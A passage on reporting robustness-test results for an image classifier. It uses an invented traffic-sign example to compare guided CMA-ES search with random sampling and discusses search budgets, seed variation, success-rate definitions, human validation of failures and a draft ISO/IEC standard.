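| Search method and test oracle | Equal budgets can find very different numbers of failures | CMA-ES, seeking the lowest margin; an answer is wrong if it differs from the label |
| Budget and stopping rule | A small budget may leave the upper limit far too high | At most 500 evaluations per image, stopping at the first failure; 340 used on average |
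| Accuracy at several budgets | It shows whether the search is still finding failures | See the next table |
| Random baseline | It shows what guidance adds | Up to 500 random draws on the same images |
| Spread over seeds | One run may be lucky | 63.8% to 64.4% over ten seeds |
| Distinct, valid failures | Near-copies and unreadable images inflate the count | 319 images newly fail; people reject 7 of a random 100 |

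The accuracies for one run at different budgets are:

| Evaluations per image | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 93.0 | 83.3 | 71.8 | 66.7 |
| Guided search | 93.0 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 64.1 |

The two methods give matching results up to ten evaluations because the guided search starts with ten random draws. By 500 evaluations, guided search has found failures on 26 more images than random sampling. Accuracy under guided search fell by 4.4 points between 100 and 500 evaluations, so a longer search would probably find more failures.

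The range over seeds is narrow, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from testing only 1,000 photographs, which is about 3 points either way at 95% confidence. If the tester counts an image as failing when any of the ten searches found a failure, accuracy drops to 63.3%. This is a tighter upper limit on worst-case accuracy, but it uses up to 5,000 evaluations per image.

The 319 failures exclude the 40 images that the model got wrong before any transformation. The attack success rate, which Zeng and colleagues use, divides 319 by the 960 images that the model initially got right, which gives 33%. If the 40 initial errors are also counted as failures, 36% of all 1,000 images fail. A report should state which rate it uses and give the counts.

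People judged 7% of the sampled failures invalid because the sign was unreadable, which suggests that about 22 of the 319 failures are invalid. If those images have no valid failure, accuracy at 500 evaluations is 66.3%, so the reported 64.1% is no longer a safe upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Of the 93 valid failures in the sample, 64 combine a tilt of more than 10 degrees with a brightness factor below 0.6. The developers could not have identified this combination from the accuracy alone, and they can work on it first.

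The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 would make only part of this list compulsory. It would require developers to document and justify how they obtained their test data, including any tool or algorithm that selected, generated or transformed it. A strict assessor might take this to cover the algorithm's settings, but the draft neither sets a search budget nor explicitly requires developers to report one. A developer could name CMA-ES and give the range of every parameter without revealing whether the search tried ten transformations per image or 500. In the invented test, those two budgets give 83.3% and 64.1% respectively.
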